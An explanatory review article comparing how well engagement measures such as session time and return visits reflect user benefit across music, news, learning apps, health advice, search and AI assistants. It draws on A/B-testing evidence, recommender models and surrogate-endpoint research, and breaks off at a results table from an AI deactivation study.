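# When time spent reflects user benefit: engagement measures compared across music, news, education, health advice and companionship

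## What does it mean for engagement to track user benefit?

Music services, social feeds, learning apps and AI assistants (general-purpose AI systems that people talk to for answers, tasks and advice) all track engagement measures, which are counts of what users do, such as minutes spent, clicks, messages, sessions and return visits. Companies use these measures to help judge their products and to help train the systems inside them, because it is much harder to observe what users gained. Engagement then serves as a proxy, or easily measured stand-in, for user benefit.

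How well time spent indicates user benefit, meaning what the user gains by the standard that fits the domain, depends on what people are doing. Someone who listens to music for an hour longer than usual was most likely enjoying it, so their benefit probably rose. If someone spends an extra hour getting an answer about a symptom, the most likely explanation is that the answer was hard to find, unclear, or frightening enough to make them look for another. That person would have been better off with a good answer in five minutes, but a measure of time spent counts both hours the same.

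### Minutes in a session, and coming back

Session time measures how long a person uses a product after opening it. Return visits measure whether they choose to open it again, and retention measures whether they are still coming back days, weeks or months later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop of platform staff and academics, uses "engagement" only for actions on an item, such as a click or watch time, and treats retention separately, as the active choice to use the platform. Many people use one word for both, which does little harm until a product change affects the two differently.

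*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), in its review of industry practice, includes an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users worked harder at refining their queries to finish the same task, and gradually came back less often. Facebook saw roughly the reverse when it limited notifications to relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI similarly says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

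Return visits seem to be a better measure than time spent for something like the symptom question, because a good short answer takes less time to read and gives the user a reason to come back. But return visits don't always reflect benefit, since people also return out of habit, after a notification, or because the problem never went away.

Whether a company optimises for engagement also depends on which level of objective is meant. An objective is the quantity that a system is trained, tuned or selected to increase, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels: a goal for a team or the whole company, a team goal that the company checks over 6 to 12 months against users who never got the new features, the figure that decides a launch after a week or two, and a term in the ranking formula.

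### Rival standards of benefit

One option is for engagement to track users' feelings. The OECD's guidelines for statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), separate affect (how good or bad a person feels around a given time) from life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life, usually measured by asking about life satisfaction). They also include eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Affect and life satisfaction can respond differently to the same event. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large lottery prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for over a decade, with significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

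The OECD counts all of this as only one part of well-being, alongside health, knowledge and skills, among other things. The natural standard for a learning app or a source of health advice is an outcome in its domain, such as a test score or a recovery. These outcomes can differ from how the user feels, since a pupil can learn a great deal during a miserable afternoon.

Another standard is what people endorse on reflection, as opposed to what they click on. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item just to find out more about it, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) traces many users' regret about their time online to conflicting preferences within the same person.

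An experiment on news articles shows how much the choice of standard can matter. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of a set of articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one recommender on each kind of answer. The "ideal" recommender tended to favour personal finance tips over a salacious paternity scandal, while the "actual" recommender tended to do the opposite. In the main study, each new participant received one recommendation, and the key comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have chosen different articles.

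The "actual" recommendations got more clicks than the "ideal" ones (52% of people chose to read them, against 40%) and higher enjoyment ratings (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But people gave them lower ratings for leaving them better off (3.20 against 3.91) and were less sure that they had spent their time well (3.87 against 4.26). Everyone read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, so these ratings do not just reflect who wanted to read it. Clicks therefore favoured the more beneficial recommendations if benefit means enjoyment while reading, but the less beneficial ones if it means feeling better off afterwards. Each person rated only one article, straight after reading it, and results might differ over weeks of use. The findings are also weak grounds for discarding engagement data, since both recommenders scored higher than a randomly chosen article on every question.

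### Four relations between use and benefit

Even when everyone agrees on the standard, "more use goes with more benefit" can mean at least four things:

- Between people: heavy users are better off than light users.
- Within a person: someone is better off in weeks when they use the product more than they usually do.
- Access: having the product makes people better off than not having it.
- Design: a change to the product that raises use makes people better off.

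It is easy to infer one of these from another, but the inference is often wrong. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* illustrates this with an example from the methodologist Hamaker. Good typists are both fast and accurate, so people who type faster tend to make fewer errors, yet any one person makes more errors when typing faster. Similarly, Pouwels et al. (2021), in *Social Media Use and Friendship Closeness in Adolescents’ Daily Lives*, found small negative links between an adolescent's use of WhatsApp or Instagram and how close that same adolescent felt to friends. Yet when adolescents were compared with one another, the heavier users had closer friendships, as *Some socially poor but also some socially rich adolescents feel closer* notes.

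Following the same person over time removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as temperament or income, but not of things that change from week to week. For example, a quiet week at work leaves more time for music and may well improve a person's mood by itself.

Measuring the effect of access to a product requires an experiment. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product and compare them with users who continue. This measures the value of the whole product relative to whatever people do without it, averaging over the time that helps them and the time that harms them. A product can therefore benefit people overall even if the last half hour they spend on it each day harms them.

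Only the design relation justifies optimising the measure. A company that optimises for minutes keeps the versions of its product that raise minutes, so the effect of those versions is what matters for users. Proxy validity is how reliably a change that raises the proxy also raises the benefit it stands for. An A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a product, can show whether one change raises both, if the test measures benefit as well as minutes. A claim about the measure in general needs many such tests.

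### A learning app, with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the between-person, within-person and access relations are all favourable, but optimising the measure still does harm.

Three pupils use an app to practise arithmetic. Each pupil's test score is 40 points, plus one point for each minute a day spent on new, difficult problems, in the app or on paper. Half of the time in the app goes on these problems, and the rest goes on easy repetition, which doesn't raise the score. Diligent pupils practise more both in the app and on paper.

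| Pupil | Daily minutes in app | Daily minutes of new problems on paper | Score | Score without the app | Minutes in app after reminder | Score after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least diligent | 10 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 46 |
| Middling | 20 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 56 |
| Most diligent | 30 | 15 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 66 |

Across the pupils, each extra minute in the app goes with exactly one extra point, but half of that point comes from the paper exercises that the diligent pupils also do. The within-person relation is just as strong. If the middling pupil does 50% more of everything in the weeks before a test, app time rises from 20 minutes to 30 and the score from 60 to 70. Taking the app away would lower each pupil's score by between 5 and 15 points.

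Now the company adds a streak reminder, a message warning pupils that their run of consecutive days is about to end. Each pupil spends ten more minutes a day on easy repetition, taking four of those minutes from solving problems on paper. Scores fall by four points, though someone who read the correlation as cause and effect would have predicted a gain of ten. Minutes and scores still correlate perfectly, and every pupil still does better than without the app, so neither fact would reveal the loss. An A/B test would reveal it by comparing these scores with those of pupils who never got the reminder.

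The result depends heavily on what the extra minutes consist of and what they replace. If the ten minutes had replaced television, scores would not have changed. If the reminder had prompted ten minutes of ordinary app use, including new problems, without displacing the paper exercises, scores would have risen by five. In that last case, minutes would have correctly indicated the direction in which scores moved.

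### Goodhart's law and surrogate endpoints

This kind of failure is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The learning app is an example of the strong form.

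Suppose each possible design has a measured value M = B + D, where B is the true benefit and D is the discrepancy between measure and benefit, and a company keeps the design with the highest M. If extreme values of D are very rare, a high M is usually a sign of a high B. If D has a heavy tail, so that a few designs have enormous discrepancies, those designs tend to score highest, and stronger selection finds more of them. This analysis assumes that benefit and discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect does not change when both have light tails. For a heavy-tailed discrepancy and a light-tailed benefit, they construct an example in which over-optimisation does occur.

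This matters because companies select heavily for engagement. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. There is also some evidence that engagement may track benefit poorly at the extremes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, "good for the world" less often and "bad for the world" more often than the average post.

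A proxy can also fail without long tails or extreme values. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that includes causal failures, in which the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so acting on the proxy, as the streak reminder does, may leave the goal unchanged.

Medicine has dealt with the same difficulty for decades in its use of surrogate endpoints. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes a surrogate endpoint as an event in the course of a disease that researchers take to be a precursor of the outcome they care about. Some surrogates work well, such as blood pressure. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so trials of a new blood pressure drug need only show that it lowers blood pressure.

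The drugs encainide and flecainide are the standard warning about relying on a surrogate measure. Both could suppress extra heartbeats in people who had had a heart attack, and doctors hoped this would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned such patients to a drug or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (about 8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (about 3.5%).

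*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes the distinction between people and designs in statistical terms. In operable breast cancer, patients whose tumours disappear under drug treatment before surgery do much better than other patients, with 0.44 times the hazard of relapse and similar events. Yet across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03). Disease-free survival is a far better surrogate for overall survival in one type of early breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials. A surrogate can predict patients' outcomes but not treatment effects partly because low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment, as diligent pupils do. A treatment can also affect the final outcome by a route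 that bypasses the surrogate, as the streak reminder did when it displaced the exercises on paper.

A good surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome it stands in for. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease progressed predicted survival almost perfectly across ten early trials (R² of 0.98). In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available, R² was 0.46. Sigerson and colleagues report the same worry about platforms, where a surrogate learned from notification experiments can be badly misleading about changes to ranking. One of their workshop participants described a company that finds that activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60, and then starts sending a notification every 7 days. Activity at 7 days then rises because of the notification, so it no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it did before.

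Platforms run far more experiments than medicine does, which gives them one large advantage. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to use data from old A/B tests to combine short-term measures into a metric for judging new ones. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites an evaluation of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions at 14 days were consistent with outcomes at 63 days 95% of the time. The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published reversals get attention because they are interesting.

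This counts in favour of engagement measures, but the long-run outcomes in these studies are business ones, such as how many people are still active. The studies therefore show that engagement now predicts engagement later. A company could use the same method to predict test scores or recoveries if it measured them in enough experiments. That condition is hard to meet, because Sigerson and colleagues find that many organisations have too few suitable long-run experiments to learn good surrogates even for business outcomes.

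## Why can the same measure work in one domain and fail in another?

Without experiments that measure benefit directly, a company has to judge in advance where engagement is likely to track benefit. Several theorists have built simple models of how the two diverge. These models can't show how often companies go wrong in practice by relying on engagement, but they suggest which features of a domain should make time spent a better or worse proxy for benefit.

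### Chips and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues start with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it. The guest finishes that too and goes home wishing they had eaten less. The host meant well, but took what the guest did as evidence of what the guest wanted. The same inference would have been fairly safe with a bowl of salad, because people seldom eat more salad than they want.

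To work out when the inference is safe online, they divide a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Only the reflective self's gain counts as user benefit. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
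- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from the next one. They call this the content's "span".
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still gaining.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is still gaining, each item brings a net v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding the two phases together gives:

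Session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Net gain = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if it expects a net loss.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. The average session then contains 10 useful items, with a total net gain of 5. The table shows the effect of increasing only the impulsive pull.

| Impulsive pull (p) | Unwanted items | Session length if the user opens the app | Net gain if the user opens the app | Does the user open it? |
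|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 | No |

If a company gradually raised p, sessions would lengthen from 10 items to 15 while the gain to users fell from 5 to zero. Past that point, users would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the level of pull that maximises engagement always leaves users with a gain of exactly zero. As long as users still gain something, the company can add a little more pull without losing them.

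The sudden exit depends on users being able to estimate how much they will gain from a visit. Someone who underestimated the app's pull might keep opening it even though the visits left them worse off, so the company couldn't rely on a fall in visitors to reveal the problem. The model also leaves out habit formation and treats every item as a random draw from the same pool.

### The content manifold

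A company cannot set p, q and v directly. It chooses content by features it can observe, such as topic, length and format, and each choice comes with some combination of the three hidden quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a company can reach its "content manifold". Whether engagement reflects user benefit depends on which combinations are in this set.

In the example above with no impulsive pull, a session lasts 10 items and the gain is 5. If the company finds better content, with q = 0.95 and v = 1.55, the session grows to 20 items and the gain rises to 11. If it finds content that merely takes longer to give people what they came for, with q = 0.95 and v = 1.2, the session also grows to 20 items, but the gain falls to 4. The company therefore can't tell from session length which change it has made.

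Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must have either a stronger impulsive pull, or both a longer span and a lower value per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This case seems more relevant to a search engine or an assistant, and it doesn't require any weakness of will.

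Impulsive pull isn't always harmful, since gripping content is often more enjoyable. Suppose that in the first example v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p. The user's gain then increases from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, but falls after that, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9. A company that optimised for engagement would help its users at first and harm them later. Removing all the pull would also leave users worse off than they could be.

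Engagement is a safe objective in this model if no content has much pull and all content has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.02 of 1.5 and the best content holds people for 10 items, optimising for engagement reduces users' gain of about 5 by at most about 0.5. The requirement of equal value is quite strict. If v can vary by 0.1 either way, optimising for engagement could select content worth 1.4 per item over slightly shorter content worth 1.6, and the user would gain about 4 instead of 6.

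These conditions can hold for some of a product's content and not the rest. In a poster on the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views and have little value. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. It keeps the house well stocked with milk, but it also buys ever larger bags of a snack that the owner is trying to ration. Consumption is a good guide to how much milk to buy but a poor one for the snack, because the owner eats more of the snack than they want to.

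### Engagement can fail people with unusual tastes

Engagement can also mislead when users always choose what is best for them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), a system recommends two items at each visit, and the user takes the better one or does something else. In the main numerical example, each option's value varies at random from visit to visit. On average, popular items are worth 1 to everybody, and doing something else is worth 0. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few enthusiasts and −1 to everyone else. If 1% of users are enthusiasts, the value to them is 99, so the average across all users is zero.

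If the system shows two popular items, a user chooses one of them about 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to about 76% for 99 users in a hundred and raises it to nearly 100% for the one enthusiast. Average engagement falls, so the niche item looks like a mistake. But the enthusiast's benefit per visit rises by about 97 points, while each of the others loses less than half a point. The number of choices doesn't reflect this, because each choice counts as one whether its benefit to the user was 1 or 99.

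Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a system maximises engagement by never recommending niche items, so it never identifies the enthusiasts. They compare this with showing one item of each type until a user's choices suggest that the user is not an enthusiast. For a platform that optimises only for the current visit, testing users this way lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average benefit by 29%. The testing reduces engagement only at the start, while enthusiasts keep benefiting, so the results improve for platforms that give more weight to future visits. The loss of engagement falls to 0.12% and then to 0.011%, while the rise in benefit reaches about 54%.

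These percentages are for the limiting case, in which enthusiasts are extremely rare and gain enormously. They receive all of the average gain, and other users do slightly worse while the system tests their tastes. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where tastes were spread more smoothly and the system had no prior knowledge of them, as long as few enough users liked niche items. The result seems most relevant where equal counts can correspond to very unequal benefits. That could be true of music, where tastes differ, and of health questions, where one query in a hundred might concern something serious.

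### What it costs to steer an algorithm by holding back

Users may be able to correct an algorithm by refusing content they expect to regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worthwhile for them. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses each user's choices to infer what kind of user they are.

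Suppose tempting content is worth 8 to a user and better content is worth 10, but the user spends longer on the tempting content. A user who refuses a tempting item gives up 8 now and gains an extra 2 in every later round. Recovering the loss takes four later rounds, so refusing benefits only someone who looks more than five rounds ahead, counting the present one. In general, the user's horizon must exceed r_b/(r_b − r_a), where r_b is the reward from the better content and r_a the reward from the tempting content. People with shorter horizons accept the tempting item, and the algorithm keeps supplying it. If the tempting content is worth only 5, a horizon of just over two rounds is enough. Steering the algorithm therefore requires looking furthest ahead when the tempting content is almost as good as the better content, though a user who doesn't steer then loses less per round.

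The threshold applies to people whose group is too small to change what the algorithm does by default. If enough users prefer the better content, the algorithm will supply it to them without this sacrifice.

A platform can reduce the burden by offering a separate way to object, such as a button that takes a little effort to click. In the same example, if clicking reduces the user's benefit by 1 and the tempting content holds people twice as long as the better content, Shirali's formula gives a required horizon of 3.5 rounds instead of 5. The analysis assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so real thresholds could be quite different. It still suggests a reason not to treat continued use as consent, since a user may dislike what the algorithm supplies but find it too burdensome to correct.

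Shirali also gives examples in which the right amount of engagement depends on the user's purpose. A longer chatbot conversation may be good for a student but bad for an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot that keeps offering validation may prolong the conversation while delaying progress. Someone who wants calm music while working could find a favourite singer distracting, but want to hear that singer for hours in the evening.

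### Features that should predict the fit

The models and a few experiments suggest five features that should affect how well time spent reflects user benefit. These are hypotheses, and the evidence from each domain could contradict them.

Timing is probably the easiest of these to observe. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) distinguishes leisure goods, which bring benefits now and drawbacks later, from investment goods, such as health clubs, where the drawbacks come first. When the benefit comes during use, people have a reason to stop once they no longer enjoy it, so time spent is some evidence of enjoyment, though not of any later drawbacks. When the benefit comes afterwards, time is part of what the user gives up to get it. Time spent may still track benefit if the activity itself produces it, as exercise does, but not if the user only wants an answer.

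*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) gives a small example of a benefit that comes after the conversation. Among the 107 people who set goals with a chatbot, neither session length nor the number of messages predicted later progress (correlations of 0.09 and 0.01), although the chatbot group made more progress than the control group. People who had longer sessions did tend to feel more accountable. These correlations compare different people, and a sample of this size could easily miss a weak relationship, so they don't show that making the conversations longer would have had no effect.

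The strength of the impulsive pull should also matter, and it depends on design as well as content. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay raises p, while suggested breaks lower both p and the average value of the feed. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 Netflix users to turn autoplay off or keep it on. Those who turned it off watched 21 minutes less a day on average, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter, but the time between sessions did not change. The model predicts this result if autoplay mostly adds unwanted items. However, the experiment measured viewing, not benefit, and participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. They may have wanted some of the lost minutes. Social media research on self-control provides more direct evidence.

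A comparison of two Facebook algorithms suggests that behaviour is a better guide to what people want when they act deliberately. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues asked American users how much they wanted to see particular posts by their friends, and compared the answers with how News Feed ranked those posts. News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race below those by friends of the user's own race, even when the user had expressed equal interest in them. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know, which recommends new friends. Users reported acting more automatically when scrolling through posts than when choosing friends. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India.

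The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the audits alone can't establish the cause. But Agan and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose films recommended by strangers. Participants randomly assigned to hurry showed a stronger preference for recommenders from their own group, and an algorithm trained on their choices was also more biased. But *The Inversion Problem* notes that people's automatic responses can be better than their deliberate ones in familiar, predictable situations.

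In the two-selves model, W represents what the time displaces, and small differences in it can reverse the result. At p = 0.8, the session in the first example brings a gain of 1. If the alternative were worth only 0.5 per item, the same session would bring a gain of 8, and if it were worth 1.2, a loss of 1.8. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) contrasts someone who would otherwise be doom-scrolling with a student who is putting off revision for an exam. A platform with good content should try to keep the doom-scroller, but would serve the student best by being less tempting or recommending nothing. Engagement therefore has a legitimate role, because worthy content does no good if people choose something worse instead. One of the researchers, for example, kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months without watching it, and finally saw the film on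 a 15-hour flight.

All of this work assumes that users can judge quality. The reflective self in the two-selves model knows the average value of the content, users in the niche-taste model pick the option worth most to them, and Shirali's users know their own rewards. If people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, they will spend time on the wrong things and return to them, even with perfect self-control. Engagement should therefore be a less reliable measure of benefit for medical advice than for songs, because listeners can judge well whether they enjoy a song, while a patient may never learn that an answer was wrong.

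Finally, use can affect other people, so user benefit may not be enough to aim for even when time spent reflects it well. A reader may enjoy passing on a false story that harms those who believe it. In the News Feed audits, some of the harm was to friends whose posts the algorithm ranked lower.

The table applies three of these features to the main domains. It leaves out displacement, which varies too much between users for a single entry. It also leaves out effects on others, which are probably largest for news and social feeds, because they are a separate question from user benefit.

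| Domain | When benefit mainly comes | Likely impulsive pull | Can users judge quality? | Prediction for extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a task | Afterwards | Weak | Often, once it is done | Often a cost |
| Music | During use | Fairly weak | Yes | Follows benefit well |
| Games | During use | Weak to strong, depending on design | Yes | Follows benefit until the pull is strong |
| Social feeds | During use | Strong | Partly | Follows benefit poorly |
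| News | Both | Moderate | Enjoyment yes, accuracy less so | Follows enjoyment better than knowledge |
| Learning tools | Afterwards | Weak, unless design adds it | Partly | Depends on what fills the time |
| Health advice | Afterwards | Strong for worried users | Often not | Follows benefit poorly |
| AI companions | During use, with possible later costs | Possibly strong | Comfort yes, long-term effects less so | Follows comfort better than reduced loneliness |

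The features are not weighted, so the predictions are least certain where the features point in different directions, as they do for companions. The predictions also describe typical products, and a company can change its own product's features. The streak reminder, for example, added pull to an arithmetic app that otherwise had little. The most informative evidence against the list would be experiments in which changes that lengthen use of a strongly tempting product also reliably leave its users better off.

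## When people want a task done, is time spent a cost?

Most people who use a search engine want to find something and leave. Search companies have also run experiments for many years, so search offers some of the best evidence on whether time spent is a cost.

### The fault that improved Bing's figures

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant compared with the results. The bug therefore appeared to advance two of Bing's main long-term goals: increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

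Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's results in an experiment, users gradually came back less often, which supports the comparison.

To find a better criterion, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

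The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so a change can affect total queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. A good change should usually raise sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more often, and lower queries per session, because they find things faster.

Suppose 1,000 users each start 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22,000. An improvement that lowers queries per session to 1.8 and raises sessions per user to 10.5 brings it to 18,900. A company that judged both changes by total queries would keep the fault and reject the improvement.

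Queries per session can also fall because people give up, so Bing's team wanted to minimise the measure only if users still completed their tasks. Bing had no good way to identify tasks, and sessions per user became a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

However, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) say in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that few experiments significantly improve sessions per user, and that even Bing lacks the traffic to detect very small effects on it. Bing's main measure of speed was therefore time to success, which is how long users take to click on a result that they don't come back from for at least 30 seconds. This measure is much more sensitive, and it treats time as a cost only until the user seems to have found something.

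Both measures can mislead. Someone who gives up on a search and tries again that evening adds a session, and a page counts as a success if a reader spends 40 seconds on it before finding it unhelpful. But the two measures often improve together, in ways that also benefit the company. In an experiment with 3.8 million affected users, Bing blocked malicious software from inserting extra ads into its pages. People came back more often and succeeded faster, and annual revenue rose by several million dollars. So a rise in revenue is not in itself a sign of harm. Kohavi, in a later book also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12% without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

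### When users get the answer without clicking

Time to success works only if there is something to click. If the results page answers the question, satisfied users leave without clicking, and so do users who have given up. This problem matters more now that search engines put AI-written answers on the page.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to watch recordings of Bing sessions and decide whether each query had succeeded. Of the 1,895 queries that ended without a click, 53.2% had succeeded, while 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click had failed. The sample deliberately includes extra sessions that are hard to interpret, so these rates don't represent Bing as a whole, but they do show that clicks alone are not enough to tell whether a query succeeded.

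The researchers then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from users' behaviour. In this model, a long time on the page suggests success if the user neither scrolls far nor rephrases the query, and difficulty if they do both. For queries without a click, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%; guessing would give 50%.

They also compared predicted success with sessions per user in 12 experiments that had significantly changed sessions per user. In the seven experiments on the ranking or presentation of results, the two measures moved in the same direction six times, and predicted success did not change significantly in the seventh. In the other five, the measures agreed once and disagreed once, and three experiments were inconclusive. This is fairly direct evidence that return visits track benefit when a change affects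 the quality of results, and much weaker evidence for other changes. However, the measure of benefit, predicted success, comes from a model that imitates outside judges, who inferred success without asking the users.

### Long conversations with assistants

This problem arises in almost every exchange with an assistant, because there is often nothing to click and users may stop typing whether they are satisfied or have given up. Most requests also look more like search than companionship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji et al. (2025), in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships or personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages.

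In most of these cases, people would presumably prefer to get an equally good result in half the time. But these categories describe what people ask about, which doesn't always show what they want from the time. Someone who asks for gardening advice may want a single instruction or an enjoyable hour of planning. A small share of messages could still matter a great deal to the people who send them.

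Even when someone wants a task finished, a long conversation can mean that hard work is going well or that the assistant keeps failing. Long search sessions are ambiguous in the same way. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, had people label 3,000 long Bing sessions, each with at least three different queries on one subject. The labellers judged that 40% of users were exploring a subject, 23% were exploring with some difficulty, and 36% were struggling to find something specific. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling ones 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance.

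The way people changed their queries did distinguish exploring from struggling. People who were exploring moved further from their first query as they went on, while people who were struggling kept trying variations of it. More than 75% of the exploring sessions succeeded, compared with fewer than half of the struggling ones.

Some evidence suggests that long conversations with assistants are often a sign that something has gone wrong. In Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues' *MonitrLLM* (2026), 26 students submitted reports on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The students reported that 30% of conversations with more than one exchange failed, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. Failed conversations averaged about six user messages, and successful ones about three. The students' satisfaction ratings averaged 4.19 out of 5 even though 23.1% of the conversations failed,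 so the ratings alone would have made the conversations look more successful than they were.

Harder tasks tend to need more messages and to fail more often, so shortening the conversations might not have prevented the failures. The students also chose which conversations to report, and there were only 26 of them.

A test of AI models suggests that the value of another attempt can depend on how many came before. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models received questions in parts and revised their answers during a conversation. In the text-only conditions, accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% by the tenth. If real conversations followed this pattern, the same number of extra messages would mean better answers early on and worse ones later. Some of the fall could be because the conversations that reached a tenth attempt were the hard ones.

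The best evidence for long conversations comes from Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, which analysed 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude. Skilled use was strongly associated with refining the work over a longer conversation. According to PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration*, users refined their requests or built on earlier answers in 85.7% of the conversations. Those conversations contained an average of 2.67 other signs of skill, compared with 1.33 in the rest.

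This makes it implausible that every extra message is a sign of failure. But these signs of skill describe users' behavior rather than their results, and a longer conversation gives a user more chances to show them. A company would need to know whether the work succeeded before it could tell good long conversations from bad ones.

### Two weeks without AI

Finishing a task quickly could also affect unrelated parts of a person's life. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a deactivation experiment on 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had held an account for at least a month. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, so the sample was very different from those in studies of AI companions.

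The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices. The table shows the differences between the two groups, adjusted for each group's starting levels.

| Outcome | Difference in SD | Statistically significant? |
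|---|---|---|
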